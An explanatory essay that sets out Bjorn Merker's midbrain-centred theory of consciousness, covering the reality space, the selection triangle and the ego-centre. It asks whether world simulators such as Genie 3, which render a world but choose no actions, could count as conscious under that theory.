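# Merker's theory of consciousness and world simulators that choose no actions

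## What is the question about world simulators and consciousness?

A world simulator is a trained model that generates video one frame at a time, computing each new frame from the earlier frames and an action that someone supplies. In Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, a person might open a forest scene and press the key for "forward". The model then draws the path from eye height, one step further on. The result looks like what a walker would see, but the person decided to walk, not the model.

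Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with the two researchers who lead the work on Genie, describes the model's task as predicting what will happen next in a world, given an agent's actions. No game engine runs in the background. If the user bumps into a ball on the floor, the ball rolls because the model predicts that it will. In this description, the agent is separate from the model and can be a person at a keyboard or another AI program that trains inside the generated world.

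These systems resemble the simulation described in an older theory of consciousness. Bjorn Merker, a Swedish neuroscientist and independent scholar according to Closer to Truth's *Merker’s Midbrain-Centered Reality Space*, holds that being conscious means inhabiting a simulation, produced by one's own brain, of a body in a world, seen from a point inside the head. He thinks brains produce it because it helps an animal choose what to do next. Genie also renders a world from a viewpoint, but something outside it chooses the actions. The question is whether that difference matters for consciousness under Merker's theory. No one appears to have published an application of the theory to these simulators, so an answer has to come from his own texts and the simulators' technical record.

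### What Merker means by consciousness

The main statement of the theory is *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, a 2007 article that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with comments from other researchers and a long reply. Merker uses the word "consciousness" in its broadest sense, for the condition that any experience presupposes. A creature is conscious if it has any experience at all, however simple, whether of seeing something, of a vague feeling, or of a half-formed impulse to move.

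Merker borrows a "scale of sentience" from Indian tradition to show the range. Its lowest step is the single word "This", which stands for bare sensation. The next, "This is so", adds that something is the case. In his reply, Merker says that in a simple animal these two steps could cover, for example, the direction a stimulus comes from, or the quality and strength of an emotion. The third step adds the creature itself: "I am affected by this which is so." The fourth turns that into a thought about oneself: "So this is I who am affected by this which is so."

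Merker counts all four steps as consciousness, though only the fourth is self-consciousness. His reason is that people can be conscious without reflecting on themselves, as when someone is absorbed in watching a river and isn't thinking "I am watching a river". He cites the psychologist Alain Morin's observation that even in people, self-reflection alternates with unreflective experience. If consciousness required self-reflection, people would lose consciousness whenever they stopped thinking about themselves. Merker calls reflective awareness a luxury of certain big-brained species.

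In his comment on Merker's article, Morin wanted to reserve serious attention for the self-reflective, "full-blown" kind of consciousness. Merker responded by asking whose full-blown consciousness should set the standard. Patients with global aphasia have lost language, a large part of a healthy adult's consciousness, and nobody would consider their awareness unworthy of study for that reason. He argued that it is better to find out first what all conscious states have in common. This seems like the right way to choose a definition, though we can't learn from a definition which creatures meet it.

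Merker's broad definition of consciousness doesn't require thoughts about oneself, so a video generator's presumed lack of them is no reason to deny that it is conscious. But responding to input doesn't show that it is conscious. Merker lists spinal reflexes, plant movements and thermostat-controlled central heating as things that respond to their surroundings in ways that don't imply experience. A world simulator that redraws the path when someone presses a key belongs with them unless it has something more.

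### Why size does not count

Merker calls his view of consciousness "architectonic". He thinks consciousness depends on particular interfaces between particular brain functions, and that a nervous system without the right interfaces stays unconscious at any size. In vertebrates, the interface he has in mind combines information about targets, possible actions and current needs. He calls this three-way dependence the "selection triangle". He contrasts his view with a "quantitative" or "graded" one, in which consciousness appears once a nervous system has grown large or complex enough.

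Merker opens with the example of a predatory box jellyfish. Four semi-independent pacemakers in its nerve net let it steer flexibly by what it senses. He sees no reason to assume that it experiences anything, because the net lacks the required structure, not because it is simple. He adds that much more complex nervous systems, with more sophisticated abilities, could also operate in "a perpetual night of unconsciousness".

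By the same reasoning, even very simple brains could be conscious. Merker says the real question of his article is whether a lamprey, a jawless fish with no neocortex, might conceivably be conscious. If it is, it would still have a visual world, even though that world may be only a flat map of directions on which potential targets show up as patches of movement against noise, with no shaped objects.

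Emmanuel Gilissen, another commentator, offered a smaller candidate, jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*. They hunt other spiders and will take a detour that leads away from the prey and puts it out of sight for a while, much as hunting lions do. Merker took the case seriously, and his procedure for seeking consciousness outside the vertebrates does not consider brain size. He wrote that the search should start with an interface between action selection, target selection and motivation that also commands the animal's orienting movements, and should then examine the interface's format.

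On the other side, Gilissen also suggested that there may be a brain volume below which self-recognition is impossible. Among primates, great apes and humans recognise themselves in mirrors and monkeys do not, and the other mammals that can do so have large brains. Such a threshold would apply to the fourth step of the scale. Merker accepts that a larger forebrain gives an animal far richer things to be conscious of, but he denies that an animal needs a large forebrain to be conscious at all.

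On Merker's theory, the scale of a video model does not by itself affect whether it is conscious. One frame of Genie's forest has more visible detail than anything he supposes a lamprey sees. More parameters and sharper pictures would add detail without creating the interfaces he requires. His theory therefore gives us no reason to think that a model is conscious because its output is realistic, or that it isn't because it is far less complex than a brain. Training at a larger scale could still lead a model to develop the right internal structure, but someone would have to find that structure, since the parameter count would not establish that it was there.

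In the exchange, the neuroscientist David Edelman disagreed with the premise that complex circuitry was unimportant for the emergence of consciousness. He thought consciousness requires richly connected structures in which signals run back and forth as they do between thalamus and cortex, though the structures need not be an actual thalamus and cortex. Anil Seth pointed to quantitative measures on which the wiring of the cortex stands out. Merker replied to Seth that nobody has a metric for the type of complexity consciousness has, so matching it to the complexity of cortical wiring rests on intuition. He added that the same wiring might equally be a good design for storing memories.

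That is a fair reply, but it applies to his own proposal too, because there is no measure of how well his preferred arrangement matches consciousness. He concedes that the claim is unlikely to be settled soon. Edelman requires a certain kind of connection as well as size, and a bigger model does not automatically have it.

### From brains to machines

Merker's argument is about nervous systems. Applying it to a computer requires the further assumption that a system's organisation matters for consciousness and its biological material does not. Philosophers often call this substrate independence. Without this assumption, there would be no reason to think that a simulator experienced anything, even if it matched the brain's organisation in every detail.

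Merker makes this assumption himself, in reply to a comment by the psychologist R. Allen Gardner about a robot vacuum cleaner. Gardner owned one that backed away from obstacles, cleaned dirtier patches more and looked for its charging station when the battery ran low. He observed that robots do more and more practical work of this kind without consciousness, and that only cost and consumer demand limit what engineers could add. Gardner thought Merker's scheme resembled the layered control systems of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Merker pointed out that Brooks's guiding principles, which included "little sensor fusion" and "no central models", excluded the very mechanism Merker was proposing.

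He ended his reply by arguing that any creature or device that moved around the world as efficiently as a vertebrate, with no more neural resources "or their silicon equivalent", would need the same kind of simulation of body and world. A device with such a simulation would be conscious, he wrote, because consciousness depends on "the format, and not the medium of its implementation".

So Merker would allow a conscious machine, though the passage is short and he introduces the idea as a hunch. He infers it from his general claim about format and offers no separate argument that silicon can do what neurons do. Unlike Genie, the device he imagines moves around in a real environment and has needs to meet. He also specifies elsewhere in the reply that his simulator is "analog", which distinguishes it from any model built out of symbols. He had no occasion in 2007 to say whether a neural network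 running on digital chips meets that condition.

The opposing view is that the material does matter. John Searle, the philosopher best known for it, held that brains cause consciousness through their specific biology, as stomachs cause digestion. He argued that a computer model of a process does not reproduce its effects, just as a model of digestion does not digest anything. More recently, Seth has tied experience to being alive, to the constant work a body does to keep itself going. If either is right, no present world simulator is conscious, whatever its layout. Merker's texts start from a different position and don't refute this one, so whatever they imply about simulators holds only for a reader who accepts their starting point.

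A separate difficulty comes from the philosopher Piotr Boltuc, who claims, as White (2016) reports, that an AI mechanism could in principle perform every function attributed to phenomenal, or felt, consciousness. Boltuc already calls robots "functionally" conscious because they perform many thinking tasks at least as well as people, "though by other means". If he is right, a machine's ability to do what consciousness does in humans is poor evidence that it feels anything. Merker can accept part of this, because he bases his case on how a system is organized, not on performance alone. But if his hunch about efficient devices is right, no system could perform these functions by other means as efficiently as a vertebrate does.

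### Format and function

Merker's theory makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about the format of the brain's simulation, which is laid out as a body nested in a world around a central viewpoint. He calls this arrangement the "reality space". The second is about the simulation's function, which is to choose the next act. A town map with a "you are here" mark has the same layout whether a lost visitor is using it to find the station or it hangs on a bedroom wall, where it guides nobody.

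Closer to Truth observes that Merker's theory is distinctive in deriving the format of experience from a control problem. On Merker's account, experience has its layout because animals must choose actions. Since animals have the layout and also choose actions, a biologist has little reason to ask what the layout would amount to without that choosing. World simulators raise the question because they may have something like the layout but do not choose actions.

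Merker's wording supports both sides. He says that the nested arrangement is "conscious by virtue of that very arrangement itself", however simple the mind that has it, which suggests that the format is sufficient. But he also says that integrating information for the best choice of the next act is "the essential reason for our being conscious in the first place". The two statements are compatible, since the reason a thing exists need not be part of what it is. A heart that surgeons keep beating outside the body is still a heart, even though it no longer pumps blood for anyone. However, Merker also describes the arrangement as "subject to motivational bias", meaning that current needs can influence it, so part of the function may already belong to the format.

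In answer to two commentators who took his scheme to be a mechanism of action selection, Merker wrote that an animal could perhaps select its actions without the reality space (the simulation), only less efficiently. Genie 3 is an example of the reverse case, because it simulates a world but chooses no actions. Merker did not discuss that case in his reply.

Does Merker's theory imply that the right format is sufficient for consciousness, or that choosing actions is part of what makes the format conscious? If the format is sufficient, a world simulator that had it would be conscious no matter who chose the actions. But a simulator that only generates the next frame could not be conscious if choosing is required, even if it simulated a world perfectly. It is also an open question whether a system like Genie 3 has the format at all.

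## What problem does consciousness solve, according to Merker?

Merker derives the reality space from two problems that mobile animals face. Their own movements change their sensory input, and they must repeatedly decide what to do next. *The liabilities of mobility* (2005) discusses the first problem and already links it to decision making. In 2007, Merker stated the second problem precisely as the selection triangle. If choosing is part of what makes the reality space conscious, and not only the reason animals have one, the case for that should come from these two arguments.

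### How movement disturbs the senses

When a person glances to one side, the image of the room slides across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It would slide in much the same way if the eyes stayed still and the room moved, so the image alone isn't enough to tell which one moved. Physiologists call sensory input that an animal causes by moving "re-afference".

Merker thinks the problem is especially bad for eyes that form images, because an image blurs when it slides. Vertebrates have a reflex that limits the blurring. As the head turns one way, signals from the inner ear's balance organs turn the eyes the other way, which holds the image still. The eyes then flick back and start again, and the image blurs only during the flick.

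Eyes that can turn independently cause a further difficulty, because a spot on the retina no longer corresponds to a fixed direction from the head. Suppose a mouse rustles 30 degrees to the right of a cat's nose while the cat's eyes point 10 degrees to the right. The cat hears the mouse at 30 degrees but sees it 20 degrees to the right of the centre of its gaze. To match the sound to the sight, the cat's brain has to allow for the position of the eyes.

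People are aware of a stable world in which they can act, but not of the corrections that make it stable. For example, a kitchen seems to stay where it is while someone looks around it. In *The liabilities of mobility*, Merker uses this contrast as evidence of what consciousness is for. People are also unaware of how thousands of muscle movements combine when they reach for a cup. Awareness therefore seems to include what an animal needs to make a decision, but not the preparation for that decision or its execution. Merker concludes that consciousness arose from "problems in the logistics of decision making" in mobile animals with centralised brains, and that it must be very old.

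The corrections themselves can't require consciousness, because on Merker's own account they happen outside it. A camera with image stabilisation also cancels the effects of its own shaking, and nobody thinks it sees anything. The stable world matters to his argument because an animal can use it to decide what to do. A commentary on his paper, *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*, discusses objections to the claim that the need for a stable world drove the evolution of consciousness, and considers what the idea implies for artificial agents.

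A world simulator's task is almost the reverse of a brain's. Given the command "turn right", it has to generate the shift in view that the turn would cause, whereas a brain has to keep that shift from making the world seem to move.

Movable eyes also give vertebrates an efficient way to sample their surroundings, provided that an animal's current needs can influence where its eyes point. For example, a thirsty animal should look for water and a frightened one for a way out. Merker's second argument is about this connection between needs, targets and movements.

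### The selection triangle

Food, shelter and mates are seldom in the same place, and an animal often can't pursue one while pursuing another. It therefore has to rank its needs, which is the motivational corner of the triangle. It could do this from its needs alone, by comparing its shortages of food and water and dealing with the larger one.

Target selection is the choice of something to approach or avoid. The animal has to detect, locate and identify possible targets while they move unpredictably. Here too, a simple rule could work alone, such as always turning towards the nearest object.

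Action selection concerns what the body can do. Merker describes an action as "a time series of bodily locations and conformations", meaning a sequence of places and postures. An animal can use an opportunity to meet a need only through its body, which usually carries out one action at a time. The animal could choose the action that takes the least effort from its present posture.

Merker accepts that each of the three choices can be made alone, and that they may even affect behaviour independently. Some nervous systems need little central control. A vertebrate dies within seconds of losing its brain, but an ant's body survives and, if stimulated enough, still performs many of its usual behaviours competently. But these behaviours no longer relate to anything at a distance.

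Making the choices separately is wasteful because the best option for each depends on the others. The best target depends on the animal's position, direction of movement and energy reserves, as well as its needs. The following example does not come from Merker.

An animal has a hunger of 0.8 and a thirst of 0.6. Food is behind it and water is ahead. The effort of reaching the food is 0.5, because the animal would have to stop and turn round, while the effort of reaching the water is only 0.1. The value of each trip is the need minus the effort. Then the animal turns, and the effort changes to 0.2 for food and 0.3 for water.

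| Position of the animal | Value of going to the food | Value of going to the water | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food behind, water ahead | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | Water |
| After the turn | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | Food |

The better choice changes from water to food, although the animal is as hungry and thirsty as before. If it ranked its needs before looking for a target, it would go for the food in both positions, because hunger is always the larger need. In the first position, it would then get 0.3 instead of 0.5.

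Choosing by effort alone happens to give the right answer in both rows, but it fails when the needs change. If thirst fell to 0.1 while the animal was still in its first position, the trip to the water would be worth nothing, but an animal that always took the easiest trip would still go.

The subtraction makes sense only because hunger, thirst and effort are measured on the same scale. Real needs, such as those for food and water, differ in kind as well as in urgency. The behaviour researchers David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in the 1970s that an animal must convert its motives into a "common currency" before it can weigh one against another. Merker extends this requirement from needs to all three corners.

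The costs in the table depend on where the food is in relation to the body. The brain has to work this out from patterns of light on the retina and signals from muscles and joints about the body's posture. Merker points out that these come in very different formats, and that the brain has direct access to neither the world nor the body. To determine that the food is behind the animal and therefore harder to reach, the brain needs a common coordinate space in which it can relate the positions of targets to the position of the body. Each movement changes this relation, and so the costs, while the animal is still deciding.

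In *Nested ontology and causal options* (2010), Merker describes the process that links the corners as "constraint satisfaction". Each choice limits the other two, and the system settles on a combination that suits all three. Merker places this interface late in the process of deciding on the next action. By then the rest of the brain has finished most of its interpretation, so the interface can work with a running summary, the best estimate of the present state of the world, body and needs.

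In the 2007 article, this interface is the reality space, and it supplies a premotor output, a signal to the circuits that control movement. In the example, the animal would have an up-to-date model of where the food and water are, how its body is placed, and how hungry and thirsty it is. Merker stresses that the simulation has nothing to do with imagining alternative courses of action, so the animal would not picture itself walking to the food and then to the water.

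This is a larger claim than the triangle alone supports. Four subtractions in the table were enough to find the better choice, and nobody would think the table conscious. Merker himself says the triangle implies a central system for these decisions but not the particular form of the three-way interface. His reasons for a spatial simulation, the mismatch between data formats and the need to decide in real time, are good engineering reasons, but he doesn't measure how much a simulation saves compared with another way of making the three choices together.

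Douglas Watt, a neuropsychologist who commented on the 2007 article, had independently reached a similar conclusion, that consciousness brings together attention, action selection and emotion. In his simplest example, an animal low on energy has to coordinate an image of food, a path to it and a signal of the shortage before it can eat. Watt said that Jaak Panksepp and Antonio Damasio had come to related views. Their agreement makes the three-way combination more plausible, but it doesn't show that the combination produces experience.

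### Everything has to pass a narrow junction

Merker also argues from anatomy that the brain has a central decision system and that it is in the upper brainstem. The forebrain includes the cerebral cortex, the large, folded outer layer of the human brain. No nerve that drives muscles starts above the midbrain, the short segment below the forebrain, so everything the forebrain contributes to behaviour must pass through the narrow junction between the two.

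In *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, Merker (2013) notes that the human neocortex has about 20 billion neurons but only about 100,000 motor neurons to express its activity in movement, or about 200,000 cortical neurons for each motor neuron. The cortex can do many things at once, but the body has to act largely in sequence, so the brain must discard or combine most of the information before it reaches the motor neurons.

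This answers the objection that a few small structures in the brainstem couldn't handle all the information in the cortex. They don't have to, because behaviour never uses more than a small part of that information at a time. An interface near the junction could receive summaries from all over the cortex and still be small. Merker thinks such an interface already existed when the forebrain of early vertebrates dealt mainly with smell, and that the cortex sent its output there as it grew.

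The bottleneck would make the upper brainstem a convenient place for a central interface, but it doesn't prove that choices are made there, because signals could pass through without any selection taking place. Some fibres from the motor cortex also run directly to motor neurons in the brainstem and spinal cord. Merker replies that these fibres are only one of many inputs to the motor neurons, so the motor cortex never controls behaviour alone. That is true, but it leaves open how much of the final selection happens at the bottleneck and how much above or below it.

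### Why suffocation is conscious

If consciousness serves the choice of the next act, a bodily state should become conscious when it becomes relevant to that choice. Merker's example is breathing. While blood levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide stay within normal limits, the brain controls breathing automatically and people rarely notice it. When the levels go too far outside those limits, people feel acute panic.

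At that point breathing harder may not be enough. Something may be blocking the airway, or the person may have climbed into a pit full of carbon dioxide. They have to remove the obstruction or get out, which means finding a target and choosing a movement. According to Merker, the need for air appears in consciousness as a feeling of suffocation because the other two corners suddenly matter. This arrangement doesn't depend on sophisticated thought, and even a very simple animal could benefit from it when a moment's hesitation might be fatal.

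The example fits his theory well, though not perfectly. The feeling of suffocation depends mostly on carbon dioxide. A person who breathes pure nitrogen still exhales carbon dioxide, so they can pass out from lack of oxygen with little warning, even though escape is just as urgent. Merker could say that animals rarely met air like this and never evolved an alarm for it. That seems right, but it means urgency alone does not make a need conscious. The brain must also have a signal of the danger that can reach the interface.

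### Where the three corners meet

Merker proposes that the three corners first came together in the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain. The target corner comes from its maps of the space around the animal. It has maps for sight, hearing and touch, stacked so that the same direction lines up from layer to layer. Animals with other senses, such as echolocation or infrared detection, have those represented there too.

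The motivational corner has two main sources. The hypothalamus, at the base of the forebrain, regulates behaviours such as feeding, defence, sex and care of the young. The periaqueductal gray, a region around the fluid-filled channel through the midbrain, helps produce emotional behaviour. Stimulating it electrically in conscious patients causes powerful emotional reactions. Both regions connect to the middle and deep layers of the colliculus.

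Information about actions comes from the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the forebrain that help select movements. Their output reaches the middle layers of the colliculus through the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure. The connections for a three-way interface therefore exist, and Merker proposes that they function as such an interface.

Merker's own study of hamsters illustrates what "target" means here. He filmed the animals as a large dark shape suddenly moved overhead, then examined the film frame by frame. The hamsters turned at once to one of two familiar escape routes, without first looking up at the shape. The threat set off the behaviour, but the target was a safe place, which makes sense as a target only in relation to what the animal needs and where it can go.

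In a comment on the 2007 article, Francisco Aboitiz and two colleagues accepted that the midbrain has an important role in orienting but doubted how much it could be conscious of. In mammals, visual neurons in the colliculus respond to where something appears or moves and are fairly insensitive to what it is. With only this information, the colliculus could not tell the food from the water in the example above. Merker would have to answer that other regions identify the objects and pass on the result. In his theory the cortex does have that kind of role, and the colliculus receives fibres from many cortical areas. The selection could then take place in the midbrain, but in a mammal it would rely heavily on information from other regions.

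### The last step but one

In the abstract of the 2007 article, Merker writes that the upper brainstem system performs "a penultimate step in action control". Circuits in the lower brainstem and spinal cord perform the last step, turning the system's choice of action into muscle contractions. If someone hears a crash on the left, the upper system selects the left as the direction to turn, and the lower circuits determine how much the eyes, head and trunk each contribute to the turn.

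The choice can still fail at the last step. Motor neurons receive signals from many sources, and Merker says that the competition for control over behaviour ends only there. A cook who has decided to carry a hot dish to the table may drop it because a spinal reflex pulls the hand away. But Merker also calls the selection of a target the final event in the brain's decision about what to do next. On his account, then, the conscious system's output leads almost directly to movement, rather than only displaying the situation to a distant decision-maker.

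In the 2013 paper, Merker describes the colliculus as a "priority gate". Different brain systems compete to determine where to turn next, and the gate lets one through. He gives two reasons for placing the gate so late in the process. The competition can run faster over the short connections of a compact structure than across the cortex. The gate also receives fairly raw sensory signals, so a sudden movement at the edge of vision can still interrupt a plan at the last moment. This is useful because looking up for an instant does little harm to someone deep in thought, whereas ignoring a falling branch could be fatal.

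The earlier article suggests, more boldly, that the bids compete in the zona incerta. This small region lies beneath the thalamus, the forebrain's main relay for signals to the cortex. By Merker's count, it connects directly with about 50 structures, from the spinal cord to the olfactory bulb, which handles smell. Its parts inhibit one another, which would suit a contest in which the strongest signal suppresses the rest. It could then send the result to the colliculus through inhibitory fibres that target particular places on the map.

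Merker also wondered whether the zona incerta might provide the origin of the coordinate system for orienting movements. In that case the decision would be made at the ego-centre, the point from which the animal experiences its world. He thought that a viewpoint "charged with changing motives" would have the essential attributes of a self, but said the idea was speculative without further evidence. If it were correct, choosing would be built into the centre of the reality space, and it would be hard to remove without disrupting the viewpoint.

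By 2013 he instead proposed that the dorsal pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, forms the best estimate that fills our experience, and that the colliculus compares the bids for the next target. He mentioned the zona incerta only in passing, as the one structure that might draw on as wide a range of information as the colliculus. The pulvinar and the colliculus are closely connected, but in this version the estimate of the situation and the choice of a target no longer have to happen in the same place.

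## How is Merker's reality space laid out?

In the 2007 article, Merker describes the reality space in one long sentence. He gives it five features:

1. A simulated body that can move. It represents what the animal's own body is doing and could do next.
2. A simulated world that stays still when the body moves. Possible targets appear in it.
3. A single system of spatial coordinates for both body and world, so that the brain can relate the position of a target to the position of the body.
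4. Motivational bias. Current needs, which the animal feels as urges and emotions, can influence the outcome.
5. Premotor output. The result goes to the circuits that turn the eyes, head and trunk towards a target.

Merker's reality space places the body and the world in shared spatial coordinates. Motivational bias connects this layout to the animal's needs, and premotor output connects it to the animal's actions, so that it can serve the selection triangle.

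Merker calls the simulated body and world "analog", by which he means spatial. In a spatial map, neighbouring points stand for neighbouring places, as on a street plan. A written list of addresses could hold the same information without being laid out like the town.

The simulated body is inside the simulated world, and the ego-centre is inside that body's head. Merker thinks these are the only body and world we ever experience. If someone looks at their hand on a table, there is a physical hand on a physical table, but what they see and feel is their brain's version of both. In his diagram, the reality space is a small area inside the brain. The physical body and the rest of the brain are outside consciousness, though signals cross the border in both directions. The simulation's purpose is to reflect the world, the body and its needs accurately, in as much detail as the species can manage.

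### The point from which we look

Everything a person perceives is in some direction from them, such as a lamp to the left or a voice behind. Merker argues that these directions all start from about the same point, the ego-centre, whichever sense is involved. For example, a light touch on a fingertip feels as if it is in the finger, but the person feels it from roughly the place from which they would see the finger, even in complete darkness. Having an ego-centre doesn't depend on thinking about oneself.

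Researchers can find the ego-centre for vision with a method that the physiologist Ewald Hering developed in the nineteenth century. The subject lines up a pin with a mark some distance away, which defines a line of sight, and then does the same with marks in other directions. The experimenter extends the lines backwards to see where they cross. According to Merker, they cross at a single point even though people have two eyes. The point is midway between the left and right sides of the head, about 4 to 5 centimetres behind the bridge of the nose, and deeper in the head than the midpoint between the eyes' centres of rotation.

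The pins show where visual directions seem to start, not where the brain computes them. Similarly, a road atlas can give every distance from central London even if its publisher is in Glasgow. But the result does support Merker in one respect. The viewpoint is not at either eye, so the brain must have worked it out by combining information from both.

Merker thinks the origin is inside the head because this makes movements easier to control. Eyes and heads mostly rotate. If the brain describes an object's position by two angles, one sideways and one up or down, it can correct for a sideways turn with a subtraction. When the head turns right by an angle θ, an object at a sideways angle a to the right moves to

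a′ = a − θ

and its vertical angle stays the same. If the brain instead recorded that the object was x metres to the right and y metres ahead, it would have to calculate x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ and y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ.

Merker notes that the brainstem uses separate horizontal and vertical systems to control both eye and head movements, even though the muscles involved are very different. The subtraction is only approximate because the eyes are in front of the axis the head turns on, so a cup close to the face shifts more than a distant tower.

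### Why nobody can find the ego-centre by looking

Merker describes an exercise for finding the ego-centre from the inside. Someone looks at a distant object and moves their attention back along the line of sight, through nearer and nearer things, until they reach the blurred edge of the eye socket, which is easiest to notice with one eye closed. Just behind that edge, they find nothing to attend to. Further back, their attention reaches the back of the head and can go on into the space behind it. The eye socket and the back of the head are both at some distance from the person attending, so Merker concludes that the person is in the gap between them.

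The philosopher David Hume searched his mind for a self and found only perceptions. Merker thinks Hume missed the self because he was looking from it. An object appears in the experienced scene at some direction and distance from the ego-centre. The ego-centre has no direction from itself, so it can't appear in the scene as an object.

For the same reason, a camera's viewpoint never appears in its photographs, but this doesn't show that the camera is conscious. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar objection in the online discussion of Merker's 2012 summer institute talk, *The Brain's Need for Sensory Consciousness*. Harnad argued that a perspective is conscious only if someone feels it, whereas a camera or telescope just has an optical field.

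Merker accepted that explaining how a mechanism works is different from explaining why there is any experience. He hoped that studying the structure of perception would eventually connect the two, an approach the philosopher Thomas Nagel had briefly suggested in 1974. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't yet answer Harnad's objection.

### The missing face

People who look down can see their chest, arms and legs, and perhaps the tip of their nose, but not the upper part of their face. In its place there seems to be an opening through which they see the world. Touch has no such gap, since people who draw a finger from their chin to their forehead feel it all the way up.

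Merker attributes the gap to how the senses fit together. Touch and hearing cover every direction around the head. Vision covers only some directions, especially in animals whose eyes face forwards, but an animal can also see its own body. The simulation therefore has to join a visual body to a visual world somewhere. On his account, the simulated body has a hole in its face, and the visual world appears through it.

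Merker considers the hole a sign that the body and world we experience are both simulated. He argues that if we were really looking forwards from a few centimetres behind the nose, we would see the inside of our own skull. Instead, someone looking out at a garden sees it through what seems to be one opening. The head they experience can't be their physical head, because tissue there would block the view.

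Part of this has a simpler explanation. Light from the garden enters the eyes and light from the forehead does not, so a camera fixed to the face wouldn't show the face either. That doesn't explain why two eyes at the front of the head produce a single viewpoint inside it, and here Merker has a better case that the brain constructs the viewpoint. But someone could accept this and still think that they see the garden itself.

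Merker also relies on experiments in which people fail to notice large changes to a picture, or miss a conspicuous event while busy with a task. He thinks these lapses show that the brain synthesises what we experience. He adds that electrical stimulation of the superior colliculus can counter them. However, the colliculus helps direct attention, so these findings also fit the view that people see the world directly but notice only what they attend to.

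### One turn of the head

The first figure in the 2013 paper shows how the layout helps with movement. A grey, ring-shaped panoramic photograph of Cardiff Castle surrounds an observer's head and represents the physical castle. Inside the head is a simulated castle, arranged around a simulated head. The part of the castle the observer can see is in colour. The rest is dotted, because the observer has it in mind only as something that would come into view with a turn of the head.

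Suppose the observer faces a gate and wants to look at a tower 40 degrees to the right. A tree stands behind the observer, 150 degrees to the right. These objects and angles are invented, but the steps follow Merker's caption.

The observer sees the tower 40 degrees to the right of straight ahead, measured from the ego-centre. To look directly at it, the observer must turn 40 degrees to the right, so the angle in the experienced scene is also the angle of the movement. The brain can send this angle to lower circuits, which divide the turn between the eyes and the head.

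The physical head then turns, and the whole castle shifts 40 degrees to the left relative to it. To compensate, the brain rotates the simulated surroundings 40 degrees to the left around the simulated head. Merker suggests that the brain works out this angle from copies of its commands to the eye muscles and from signals from the balance organs in the inner ear.

| Object | Direction from the head before the turn | Direction from the head after the turn | Direction after adding the turn back |
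|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Straight ahead | 40° left | Straight ahead |
| Tower | 40° right | Straight ahead | 40° right |
| Tree | 150° right | 110° right | 150° right |

The last column matches the first, so the observer feels their head turn and sees the castle stay where it is.

The brain rotates the surroundings in the model to keep them still. The coloured sector stays in front of the simulated head because it always contains whatever is in front of the eyes. After the turn, it contains the tower. If the rest of the surroundings had not rotated too, the tree would still be at 150 degrees in the model, and the observer would turn too far to look at it. The brain also briefly suppresses vision while the eyes are moving, which hides the blur.

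Walking is more complicated, because the directions of near things change faster than those of distant things, so the brain can't correct the whole scene with one angle. Merker claims the advantage only for movements that turn the eyes, head and body towards a target, and other circuits handle movements such as shaping the hand around a cup. He still considers turning movements the brain's main output, because the gaze almost always reaches a target before the hand. The arm and fingers follow it, he writes, "as if attached to it by elastic bands".

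### Settling on one reading of the present

In the castle example, the brain knows exactly where the tower is, but real brains have to infer this from ambiguous signals. A small image on the retina, for instance, could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. By 2012, Merker had made this uncertainty central to his theory. He proposed that the cortex represents the probabilities of different interpretations, and that a structure outside the cortex reduces them to a single best estimate.

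A simple calculation, which is not Merker's, shows why the brain might wait before settling on an estimate. Suppose that an animal hears a rustle about 50 degrees to its right, with a typical error of 10 degrees. It also sees something move at about 40 degrees, with a typical error of 5 degrees. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each direction by one divided by the square of its error:

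(50/100 + 40/25) ÷ (1/100 + 1/25) = 42 degrees

If the two senses had supplied only their best estimates, without the margins of error, the animal would have had no reason to trust its eyes more. It would probably have taken the midpoint, 45 degrees.

But the animal needs a single angle to turn its head. Merker proposes that a "global best estimate buffer" below the cortex settles on one estimate of the present and holds it until the next one replaces it. The eyes move several times a second, so the buffer has only a few hundred milliseconds to settle on each estimate. He claims that the contents of the buffer are conscious and that no other brain activity is.

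This would explain why experience is usually definite. People can see a line drawing of a cube in either of two ways, but never as a blend of the two. It is less clear why the brain would have to form the estimate outside the cortex. Merker says there are reasons for the cortex to avoid settling on final estimates within its own operations, and the calculation above illustrates one. But a late stage of cortical processing could also form the estimate after all the evidence was in, so the argument is better evidence for when the brain forms its estimate than for where.

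### Room for a whole world

The structures below the cortex are small, so Merker also had to show that one of them could hold everything a person experiences at a given moment. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so most of the visual field needs little detail. Merker cites a 1999 calculation by Rojer and Schwartz, based on how sharpness declines towards the edges. They found that everything a person sees in monochrome with one eye could be represented by about 164,000 picture elements, equivalent to an image of about 405 by 405. From this he roughly extrapolates that all the senses together would need a few million neurons.

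Merker estimates that the human superior colliculus has about 5 million neurons, or about 30 for each of the 164,000 picture elements. Those 30 would have to cover colour, depth, the second eye and the other senses. We can't tell from the calculation whether they could, because that depends on how neurons represent such things. But the calculation does make it plausible that a small structure could hold the finished estimate. The probabilities from which the brain derives the estimate need far more capacity, and Merker leaves those to the cortex.

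A commenter on the 2012 talk worried that a detailed mental model would be too demanding for the brain. Merker answered that the model is exactly as detailed as our experience, because its contents are our experience. If he is right, the model needs no more than the 164,000 elements and their equivalents for the other senses.

### From the midbrain to the pulvinar

In 2007, Merker proposed that the reality space first evolved in the roof of the midbrain, but he attributed most of the content of adult human experience to the cortex and thalamus. In 2013 he concluded that the colliculus, part of that roof, probably could not host that experience. People experience a colourful world of solid objects, but cells in the colliculus respond to coloured patches without distinguishing between colours, and they seem to carry little information about depth.

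Merker therefore proposed the dorsal pulvinar as the site of the best-estimate buffer. It exchanges signals with many high-level areas of the cortex, including areas for vision and hearing, and also receives signals from the colliculus. Unlike most of the thalamus, it contains inhibitory cells with long connections. These connections might allow inputs from different cortical areas to constrain one another until the pulvinar settled on an estimate consistent with them all. They are still too short for one input to suppress all the others, which would fit with combining inputs in this way.

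Merker also cites a study in which activity in the pulvinar reflected awareness of a stimulus more closely than activity in visual areas of the cortex did. He acknowledges that such findings don't prove his proposal and that the detailed wiring is still unknown.

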